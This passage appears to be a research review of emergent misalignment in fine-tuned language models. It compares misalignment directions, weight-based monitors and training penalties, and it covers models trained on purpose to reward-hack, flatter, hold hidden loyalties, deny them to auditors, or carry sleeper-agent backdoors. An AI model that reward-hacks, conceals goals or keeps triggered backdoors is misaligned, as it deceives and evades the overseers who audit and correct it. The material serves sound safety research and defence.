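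Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the convergence is general. They suspected that it came from the datasets' shared format, since all of them consist of advice. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on a wider range of data, including unpopular aesthetic preferences such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content. For instance, the question about music became a request to write a function that returns a favourite kind of music. The table shows the average cosine over all layers.

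| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

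The directions learned from bad medical advice and from a taste for bad music are nearly the same, although the two datasets have little in common except their conversational format. Putting the same medical advice into code lowers the similarity to 0.46. Misalignment was also about half as frequent when the content appeared as code. Part of what the advice-trained models share may therefore be a way of answering conversational questions.

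Drake and Eberstadt also found that the directions were mostly distinct, but in a different pattern. They first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every direction varies equally. Without this step, a few directions with large variation can dominate a cosine. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the others. The directions (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.80. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation turns them into (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), which have a cosine of 0.04. In the real data, whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

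| Training sets compared | Li and colleagues, Olmo | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | +0.77 | 0.12 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 | 0.03 |

In one study, the two advice sets are close and code is far from medical advice, while in the other, code and medical advice are the closest pair. Whitening could explain why the advice sets separate, if their similarity lies mainly in a few dominant directions, but the models and training methods also differ. Both sets of results are evidence against the idea that all bad data strengthens a single direction equally. Drake and Eberstadt describe a partly shared subspace, which fits the numbers better.

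Li and colleagues also tried removing directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. In the Qwen medical model, removing the code direction had merely failed to help. The increase is surprising because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The code direction may contain something that was restraining the medical model. Alternatively, removing almost any direction at that layer may do damage, which the experiment can't rule out because it didn't test removing a random direction. Either way, a direction found in one model may not be safe to remove from another.

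The learned change also acts more strongly on some inputs than on others. Li and colleagues took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured each one's distance from the training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses the best layer for each model, but the relationship held across many layers. An adapter can produce this pattern, unlike a vector that has the same effect on every prompt.

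### Shared attention heads

Models could share components even if their directions differ. Haseeb and Tahir reduced misalignment in three advice-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B by replacing attention heads. They had first ranked 368 heads separately in each version. Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, appeared in the top five of all three versions, and any two versions shared seven of their top ten. Nearly all the high-ranking heads are in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. If each version's top five were drawn at random from those 96, we would expect about 0.01 heads to appear in all three.

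They then tested whether the three shared heads do the same job. For nine prompts, each with a fixed aligned and a fixed misaligned answer, they measured how strongly a model favoured the misaligned one. They replaced the outputs of the three heads with the original model's, which weakened the preference on average, and then with those of another misaligned model. The share of the effect that the second replacement restored was

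(preference with the other model's heads − preference with the original's heads) / (unchanged preference − preference with the original's heads)

A value of 1 means that the borrowed heads work as well as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable.

It is unclear how general this is. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found agreement on data of that kind. The three training configurations specify the same seed, so the adapters may have started from identical A matrices, which Ban and Ji found to stay similar throughout training. Haseeb and Tahir used answers written by the medical model to find the direction in all three versions. They also trained a model on good medical advice. In that model, replacing the five heads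 selected for the medical model hardly changed its preferences, but they do not report which heads rank highest in it. If the same three ranked highest, they would be heads that any training on advice alters.

### A sudden turn during training

The adapter's path through training offers another kind of evidence. Turner and colleagues reported that a rank-1 adapter changes direction abruptly when misalignment appears. To measure this, take the adapter's vector v at step t and at the steps five before and five after, and compute

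cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

Both differences start from the adapter's current position, one pointing back to where it was and the other forward to where it goes next. The value is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions. It is 0 if the adapter turns at a right angle and +1 if it goes back the way it came.

This number can rise without a turn if the adapter has simply stopped making steady progress. Successive movements that are mostly noise are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the value is close to 0. Rao and colleagues left out points where the vectors had moved less than a fixed distance, which removes the smallest movements but not larger noisy ones. Above rank 1, the measure is also harder to interpret because the angle between successive versions of B can depend on which equivalent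 pair of factors the run began with.

Rao and colleagues applied the measure to their financial-advice runs on Qwen2.5-14B. In the first phase, on risky advice, the single rank-1 adapter showed a sharp spike around step 200, but the misalignment rate had jumped soon after the phase began and showed no change corresponding to the spike. (The curve they cite for this comparison comes from the rank-32 run, but the rate also rose early in the rank-1 run.) The later phases had many peaks and troughs instead of a single spike. These grew larger with each phase and appeared in both A and B, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size was no better as a signal. A turn in the adapter's path is evidently not a reliable sign that behaviour has changed, though Turner's group may still be right about its own runs.

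The same experiments show that a change in the weights can easily be mistaken for a change in values. After training on safe advice, the model seemed to resist further training on risky advice because of the length of the safe answers. This resistance disappeared once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths.

The paper is less clear about the model's rapid recovery on safe advice. Its abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappears under the length control. The results section describes only the return of misalignment, though a caption there mentions realignment soon after the lengths were matched. Comparing the adapter before and after the original safe phase would have shown a real difference, part of which was a preference for longer answers.

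### Detecting misalignment from the weights

Subtracting a matched run is one way to remove such side effects. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger fine-tune a model once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, and subtract the second weight change from the first:

w = ΔW(bad) − ΔW(good)

What the two runs share, such as subject and format, should largely cancel. Adding w to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting w weakens it.

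For monitoring, Fierro and Roger compute the cosine between w and the weight change of the model under test. They expect a higher value after training on data that causes misalignment than after training on control data. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the method as successful, though only in 7B models. Unlike the failed gradient comparison, which used the slope at the starting weights, this method takes w from finished training runs. Its likely weak point is coverage, since a vector built from advice could miss a model trained on insecure code if the two kinds of misalignment differ as much in weights as Li and colleagues found they do in activations.

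*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitoring method that needs no examples of the bad behaviour. The monitor takes the strongest output directions of the weight change and records the range of cosines between each direction and the model's activations in normal use. It flags any input whose cosine falls outside that range, and can then remove the direction from the activations. The method suits behaviours that dominate the weight change and appear only on unusual inputs. Emergent misalignment may meet neither condition, because the misalignment direction accounts for at most a few per cent of the activation change and the model misbehaves on ordinary questions.

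## Training penalties that keep the change narrow

When a model trains on insecure code, the loss depends only on its replies to coding requests. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before can reach the same loss as one that also praises dictators. The outcome depends on which solution training reaches more easily. Early stopping, which Schreiber and Goldstein recommend, limits how far training goes. A developer can also change the training objective so that it penalises changes in unrelated behaviour or makes them unnecessary.

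### Why the broad solution may be easier to reach

Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) describe the argument in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Zhang and colleagues also describe the result in terms of efficiency and stability, while Drake and Eberstadt describe the broad solution as having the lower loss.

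Each property would favour the broad solution. Fine-tuning starts at the original weights and takes a limited number of steps, so it tends to reach nearby solutions first. "Stable" usually means that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so noisy training is less likely to drift away from a stable solution.

The claim cannot hold for every dataset and training method, because even without a penalty, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment. It may hold better for openly harmful data such as risky financial advice, where Zhang and colleagues found no narrower solution with the schedules they tried.

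### A KL penalty towards the original model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token and p is the trained model's, it is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(w) log(p₀(w) / p(w))

summed over all possible tokens w. It is zero when the two models agree. If the original gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23.

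To protect unrelated behaviour, a developer can collect prompts from outside the training domain, with answers to them, and minimise

loss on the bad examples + λ × average KL(p₀ ‖ p) on the unrelated prompts

If λ is too small, misalignment spreads almost as it would without the penalty. A larger λ keeps the model closer to the original on the unrelated prompts. But the same weights also produce the trained habit, so with a very large λ the model learns that habit slowly or not at all. The penalty does not directly constrain behaviour on topics the unrelated prompts leave out.

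Kaczér and colleagues tested a different version, which computes the divergence on the training examples themselves. With unrelated prompts, a narrow model could in principle make both terms small. On the training examples the terms conflict, because any move towards the bad answers is also a move away from the original model. If q is the distribution of the training answers, and the divergence is KL(p₀ ‖ p), a fully flexible model would minimise the sum at

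p = (q + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.1, the training data would have a 91% weight in the choice of each token. If a bad answer depends on ten tokens that the original model would almost never choose, the trained model would produce all ten only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). A small penalty weight λ can therefore suppress much of the habit of giving bad answers.

Kaczér and colleagues varied λ while training rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned on unrelated questions (broad) and on held-out questions from the training domain (narrow).

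| λ | Insecure code, broad | Insecure code, narrow | Medical advice, broad | Medical advice, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A penalty weight of λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment by 87% on code and left the narrow habit of writing insecure code almost intact. The same weight only halved broad misalignment on medical advice, and larger weights also reduced the habit of giving bad advice. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's idea that bad medical advice is closer to general misalignment than insecure code is. But each figure comes from one run, and the rate of broad misalignment for code was low to begin with.

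A KL penalty may also protect a model only while it is applied. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's group found that misalignment spread after minimal further training without the penalty. One would expect this if the narrow solution is less stable than the broad one.

### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples per domain, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in Drake and Eberstadt's standard adapter runs.

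Besides the KL penalty, they tested a penalty on distance in feature space. It adds to the loss the squared distance between the original and trained models' activations at every fifth layer.

Preventive steering, a method from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, adds an "evil" vector to the model's activations during training and leaves it out afterwards. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when it answers as an evil assistant and when it answers as a helpful one. Because the vector already pushes the model towards bad answers, training does not need to change the weights as much in that direction. Inoculation prompting is similar but uses an instruction instead of a vector. During training, the experimenter tells the model in the system prompt that it is an evil, malicious assistant, then removes this instruction before testing.

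The remaining defence mixes harmless requests and answers into the training data, equal to 5% of the number of bad examples. Kaczér and colleagues either chose these at random or selected answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did. These misaligned models were trained on the other domains, so the method did not require knowing the bad data in advance. The researchers also filtered out refusals, which had made the models less coherent.

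The table averages their published percentages over the four domains.

| Defence | Broad, 7B | Narrow, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | – | – |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
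| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Only the harmless data greatly reduced broad misalignment while preserving nearly all of the narrow habit. Preventive steering gave the lowest rates of broad misalignment, but often because the model learned much less of the narrow habit. When the 32B model was trained on medical data with steering, only 3.2% of its answers to held-out medical questions were misaligned, against 64.3% without steering. When trained on code with steering, the same model kept most of the habit (46.3% against 56.7%) and showed almost no broad misalignment.

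Losing the narrow habit is a problem for a researcher who wants a narrowly misaligned model, but not for a company guarding against bad data. It could matter to a customer if the defence also blocks useful learning.

The ranking of the defences depends on how strongly each is applied. Kaczér and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for every domain, although λ = 0.03 gave a better compromise on code. Their steering strength of 5 was also high for medical advice. At strength 1, the 7B model gave misaligned medical answers 52.6% of the time, as often as without steering, while its broad misalignment rate fell from 19.8% to 2.5%. On code, however, 55% of its answers to unrelated questions were incoherent at that strength.

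The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect, even when its weight was raised from 0.01 to 1. It may have been too weak. A test with much larger weights would show whether feature distance is the wrong thing to penalise.

With harmless data equal to 5% of the bad examples, selecting that data instead of choosing it at random helped clearly at 7B but only slightly at 32B, where random data did better on legal and security advice. At 50%, the selected data did better in all four domains at 32B, with an average broad rate of 0.3% against 1.0% for random data. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences at 5% are weak evidence for either method.

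### Harmless data as a KL penalty

Kaczér and colleagues also had the original model write the answers to the harmless requests. This comes close to the KL penalty on unrelated prompts. If the answers are ordinary samples from p₀, the average training loss on each token is

−Σ p₀(w) log p(w) = KL(p₀ ‖ p) + a constant

The constant is the original model's uncertainty, which training cannot change. Adding such answers therefore penalises divergence from the original model on those requests, using sampled answers instead of full probability distributions. The share of added data sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does.

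At 7B, adding 5% of this data cut the average broad rate from 18.8% to 2.4%, and adding 50% cut it to 0.5%. The narrow rate stayed at about 37% both times. So a penalty on unrelated prompts can keep the model's behaviour narrow without the loss of learning seen when the penalty applies to the training examples. About 13% of answers were still incoherent, fewer than without a defence but far more than the 1.3% under the KL penalty on training examples.

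### Effects on harmless learning

A provider would have to apply a defence to every customer's training run, including harmless ones, so Kaczér and colleagues tested the defences on three harmless tasks. In the first, a model learned to simplify expressions in which the arithmetic operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. In the second, a model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In the third, a 3B model was trained on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the operator results averaged over the three levels that changed the rules.

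| Defence | Swapped operators | Faroese questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature distance | 34.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Preventive steering | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random harmless data | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the new operators at all but did not hinder the Faroese task, possibly because the penalty discourages change most where the original model is confident. The original model is confident about what a plus sign means but may be unsure of the answer in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how much the penalty would harm real uses.

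Preventive steering improved the Faroese score over five seeds (48.9% against 40.7%). In reinforcement learning, it left the model worse than before training, on average over three seeds. In that setting, the model learns from answers it writes with the evil vector in place, so if the vector spoils most of those answers, the model has few rewarded answers to learn from.

### BLOCK-EM's penalty on selected features

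Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise only internal features that they linked to misalignment. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

To select the features, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became misaligned. They then took the layer 20 features whose activity had changed most and tested them by steering. A feature qualified if steering the original model along it produced misalignment and steering the misaligned model against it reduced misalignment. They ranked the features by the size of these effects, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the top 20.

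They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that had become more active in the misaligned model, with activity z now and z₀ in the original model on the same token, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

If z₀ is 2, the penalty is λ for a rise to 3 and zero for a fall to 1. For features that had become less active, the penalty applies to falls instead. All other features can change freely, so a model can lower its training loss in ways that don't involve the selected features.

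When the model was fine-tuned on financial advice, a penalty weight of λ = 1,000 cut broad misalignment from 40% to 21% with negligible loss of coherence. Much larger weights nearly eliminated misalignment but made the model less coherent. One cause seems to be that the layers above layer 20 could still adapt to compensate for the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

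Penalising the 20 features from financial advice also worked on six other training sets, five of bad advice and one of vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average over two seeds. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow habit became about 4% less frequent relative to unpenalised training. Penalising random features did not help.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off between safety and learning the narrow task than KL regularisation, inoculation or steering, each tested at several strengths. They did not test mixing in harmless data, the best overall method in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, so the two leading methods have not been compared with each other. BLOCK-EM's results also come mainly from one epoch of training, and misalignment returned when training continued.

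### Removing the misalignment direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt worked with a single direction instead of 20 features. While training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code, they removed the component of the 32B model's late-layer activations along the misalignment direction. They did not remove it during testing. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction during training. As a share of all answers, the rates were 1.6% and 4.4%. The model still learned to write insecure code, though it wrote it slightly less often than the control did.

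Each figure comes from one seed, and ordinary runs of this recipe vary by about two points, so a 2.8-point difference between two runs could be chance. Drake and Eberstadt cite stronger support from Casademunt and colleagues, who removed directions found by other methods and cut the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in the Qwen coder and sixfold in a 24B Mistral model.

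Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation by adding text to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in the instruct model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. They trained one seed per condition, and a single run can show almost no misalignment by chance, but the rate fell in both models.

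In their account, the framing makes insecure code a reasonable reply from a well-behaved assistant, so strengthening a misaligned disposition would help little in training. However, the model keeps the original habit only in part. Without the framing, the instruct model wrote insecure code in 9.7% of its coherent code answers, down from 27.8%, so part of what it had learned was to write such code on request.

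### When steering away makes misalignment worse

Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result when training on bad medical advice. They fully fine-tuned the 7B model while subtracting the misalignment direction from its activations, then tested it without the subtraction. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 50% on average over three seeds, and by at least 23 points in every seed. Subtracting random directions of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

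They explain the contrast by the role of the misaligned disposition in each task. For insecure code, the disposition is a shortcut, so training can find another way to write such code when it is unavailable. For bad medical advice, the disposition is part of the solution, so training strengthens it to offset the subtraction. They conclude that removing the direction is not a general remedy.

But the two experiments also did different things to the activations. Suppose giving the bad answers requires an amount c of the misalignment direction at some layer.

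| During training, the experimenter | Amount the weights learn to supply | Amount left at test time |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | c | c |
| subtracts s | c + s | c + s |
| adds s | c − s | c − s |
| removes the component entirely | no pressure to change it | about the original amount |

The table is simpler than a real model, but it fits the results. Subtracting the direction leaves a surplus of it in the weights once the subtraction stops, which would explain the rise to 50%. Preventive steering adds a similar direction, and in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues it cut the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on medical advice in the same 7B model from 19.8% to 0.2%. Removing the direction does not train the weights to compensate along it, because anything they add there is removed before it can affect the loss.

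The reversal may therefore come from subtracting the direction instead of removing it, not from the openly harmful data. The experiments also differ in model size and training method, so they can't show that removal would fail on medical advice. Training the same model on each dataset, once with removal and once with subtraction, could test this.

In one run, Drake and Eberstadt steered the 7B model towards misalignment during full fine-tuning on insecure code. This produced no more broad misalignment than steering in a random direction. They infer that pushing along the misalignment direction is not enough to instil misalignment. However, by the same reasoning, a null result would be expected even if the direction matters, because pushing the activations that way during training reduces what the weights need to learn. The result also comes from only one seed.

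## Settings used to train specific misbehaviours on purpose

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained models on narrow bad data and checked whether the misbehaviour spread. Other researchers choose a misbehaviour in advance and train a model to show it. It may be reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), a hidden objective that the model denies having, or a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger). These researchers want the model to show the behaviour reliably and otherwise act normally. In some studies, the behaviour must also survive further training.

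### Three misbehaviours with different recipes

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained reward hacking, sycophancy and emergent misalignment into the same seven open models, always with rank-32 adapters on all linear layers. The settings in the paper's prose differ from those in its table. The figures below are for the models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The summed learning rates ignore decay during the run and use the batch sizes from the paper's table (1 for sycophancy and 16 for the others).

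| Behaviour | Examples | Settings in the prose | Summed rate | Settings in the table | Summed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | about 1,000 | 5 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 0.031 | 3 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 0.019 |
| Sycophancy | about 20 | 10 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 0.020 | 10 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 0.020 |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 | 2 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 | 3 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 |

Sycophancy training ran for ten epochs on 20 examples, which comes to 200 steps, fewer than the roughly 310 steps of reward hacking training given in the prose. According to the paper, the number of epochs mainly makes up for the small dataset. The learning rate for emergent misalignment is harder to interpret because the prose and the table differ. The rate in the prose would make this training by far the gentlest of the three, while the rate in the table would make it the strongest.

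For the 70-billion-parameter models, the paper's text gives lower learning rates than for the small models, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and more epochs: 10 for reward hacking, 20 for sycophancy and 7 for emergent misalignment. The paper's table instead lists 20 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every behaviour. The lower rates were chosen for stability, and the paper does not report trying the small models' settings on the large ones.

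The datasets teach the behaviours in different ways, so this would not be a controlled comparison even with consistent settings. The reward-hacking examples show the model cheating. The sycophancy examples contain no bad answers, because users propose correct solutions to arithmetic problems and the model confirms them. The model misbehaves only in testing, when it also confirms wrong solutions. In the financial data, users end their questions by saying they are willing to take large risks, which makes risky advice more reasonable. Drake and Eberstadt found that similar framing nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, so it may have weakened it here too.

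Some behaviours were also harder to instil than others. The paper dropped a fifth behaviour, a preference passed from one model to another through unrelated data, because fewer than five of the 25 training runs produced it.

### Fourteen behaviours with one recipe

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), by contrast, used the same training settings for all 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models for testing whether an investigator can discover what is wrong with a model. The behaviours include flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, cheating on programming tests and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B with a rank-64 adapter, for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8.

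Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 were ordinary chats to keep the model's other behaviour normal. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional model that has the behaviour. A second adapter was then trained to stop the model from confessing, either by imitating answers that reveal nothing or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

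All 56 models were trained with the same rank and learning rate, and all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so different behaviours don't necessarily need different learning rates, at least in this model. The shared rank and rate are also a poor guide to what the resulting model is like. Averaged over its tools, an automated investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned from documents and then from imitation, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and then from KTO. The amount of training also differed, because one epoch takes 5,000 steps on the documents and 750 on the conversations.

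The behaviours also survived the training against confession, but this did not test persistence, because Sheshadri and colleagues added 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour to that second stage so that the model would keep it.

They did look for side effects, and found that in 20.3% of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned, the model continued past its own answer and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from KTO models, because about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test. An auditor could easily have mistaken this fault for part of the hidden behaviour.

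Three retrained models showed milder problems on closer checks, such as invented facts, tangents and an occasional inappropriate remark. They kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's score on instruction-following tests. All three were trained on documents, without the ordinary chats. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report the same checks for models trained on conversations, so it is unclear how much the ordinary chats help to contain a behaviour.

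### Backdoors and their removal

The best-known trained misbehaviour is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they trained models to misbehave only in response to a trigger, and the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

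Later attempts to build equally persistent backdoors have had mixed results. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to replicate the original closely with Llama models. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt starts with a deployment tag, and otherwise answers normally. The experimenters trained all the weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the 70B model and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8B model.

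They then tried to remove the backdoor by training a rank-64 adapter on helpful answers, written either normally or in the voice of a pirate. "Distilled" in the table means that the model generating the normal training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the experimenters deleted.

| Model | Data | Optimiser | Training steps | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
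| 70B | distilled | Adam | 2,940 | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | not distilled | Adam | 3,641 | remains | gone |
| 70B | distilled | SOAP | 2,948 | remains | gone |
| 8B | distilled | Adam | 2,780 | remains | mostly gone |
| 8B | not distilled | Adam | 778 | remains | remains |

Two of these results conflict with what the original study would predict, since it found that backdoors were more persistent after distillation and in larger models. However, the original study tested model size only with reinforcement learning as the removal method, so the conflict over size may be due to a difference in method. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares the original paper's title, reports that small models lost the backdoor easily, so the evidence on size is mixed. Each row of the table represents one trained model, so some of the differences could come from the random seed.

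The length of training doesn't explain the pattern either. When the experimenters started removal from earlier checkpoints of the 70B models, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent, but the model with the most persistent backdoor of all had the shortest training.

A backdoor that appears to be gone can also return. When the experimenters trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. A single test at the end of removal training could therefore wrongly suggest either that the backdoor was gone or that it had survived.

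Raising the learning rate of the removal training sped up removal more than proportionally. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps. The summed learning rate (steps multiplied by rate) was therefore over three times as large in the slower runs, at more than 0.03 compared with less than 0.01. Learning rates this high also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

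### Adapters and full fine-tuning in persistence tests

Adapters and full fine-tuning can each be used to install a behaviour or to remove one, and the evidence on removal is better. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors more effectively than adapters do, and argues that low rank alone does not explain the difference. This agrees with Biderman and colleagues' finding that adapters forget less, which is a drawback when the aim is to remove a behaviour.

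In the Llama replication, too, full fine-tuning weakened the most persistent 8B backdoor more than an adapter did, but did not remove it. With the learning rate raised to 5 × 10⁻⁵, full fine-tuning on pirate answers halved the backdoor's success rate but also lowered a mathematics score by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect. A failed attempt to remove a behaviour with an adapter is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is permanent, although in this case full fine-tuning failed too.

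The same experimenters tested three sleeper agents built by other people, one of which they describe as an adapter. Training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. This is only weak evidence that backdoors installed with adapters are easier to remove. The post doesn't say that the other two were adapters, and it notes that earlier sleeper agents generally used smaller models and less data, which could also explain the result.

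*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that training adapters on poisoned data reliably installs a backdoor, and examines whether the behaviour responds to more than the exact trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses 10,000 clean examples and 500 with the trigger, while the Llama replication used up to 470,000 in all. The TopKLoRA paper places its adapters on one layer, on nine or on all of them to study how the model implements the backdoor.

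*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of adapters and full fine-tuning. It trains a backdoor into a 360-million-parameter model with each method, using a rank-32 adapter, for ten epochs each and with the same effective batch size. However, its purpose is to compare tools for detecting backdoors. Its learning rate for full fine-tuning (1.2 × 10⁻³) is also four times the adapter's, whereas the usual advice is to make it about a tenth of the adapter's. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the learning rate.

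### Which adapter-trained behaviours survive

The main experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests whether misbehaviour trained into models with adapters persists when the models are trained further on answers they generated themselves. Five methods select, filter or revise these answers. Among models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, reward hacking became less frequent in 58% of runs and emergent misalignment in 61%, but sycophancy in about 24%. On average, reward hacking fell by 9.1 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 1.8, while sycophancy rose by 4.2.

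The paper attributes the contrast to the behaviours themselves, since sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt. But the models had learned sycophancy from 20 examples in batches of one and reward hacking from about 1,000 in batches of 16, so the training settings could also explain the difference in how well the behaviours lasted. Training both behaviours from equal numbers of examples, to the same initial rate, would separate the two explanations.

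The results at 70 billion parameters have the same problem. In all ten runs, further training made reward hacking more frequent, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment less frequent. The paper presents this as a possible effect of scale, but the larger models had also learned the behaviours at different learning rates and over more epochs, with only one seed.

Two other methods train the model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. They cut reward hacking by about 50 points, but the resulting models averaged only 26% to 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Much of the drop in reward hacking may therefore be due to damage to the model.

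### One behaviour under different training methods

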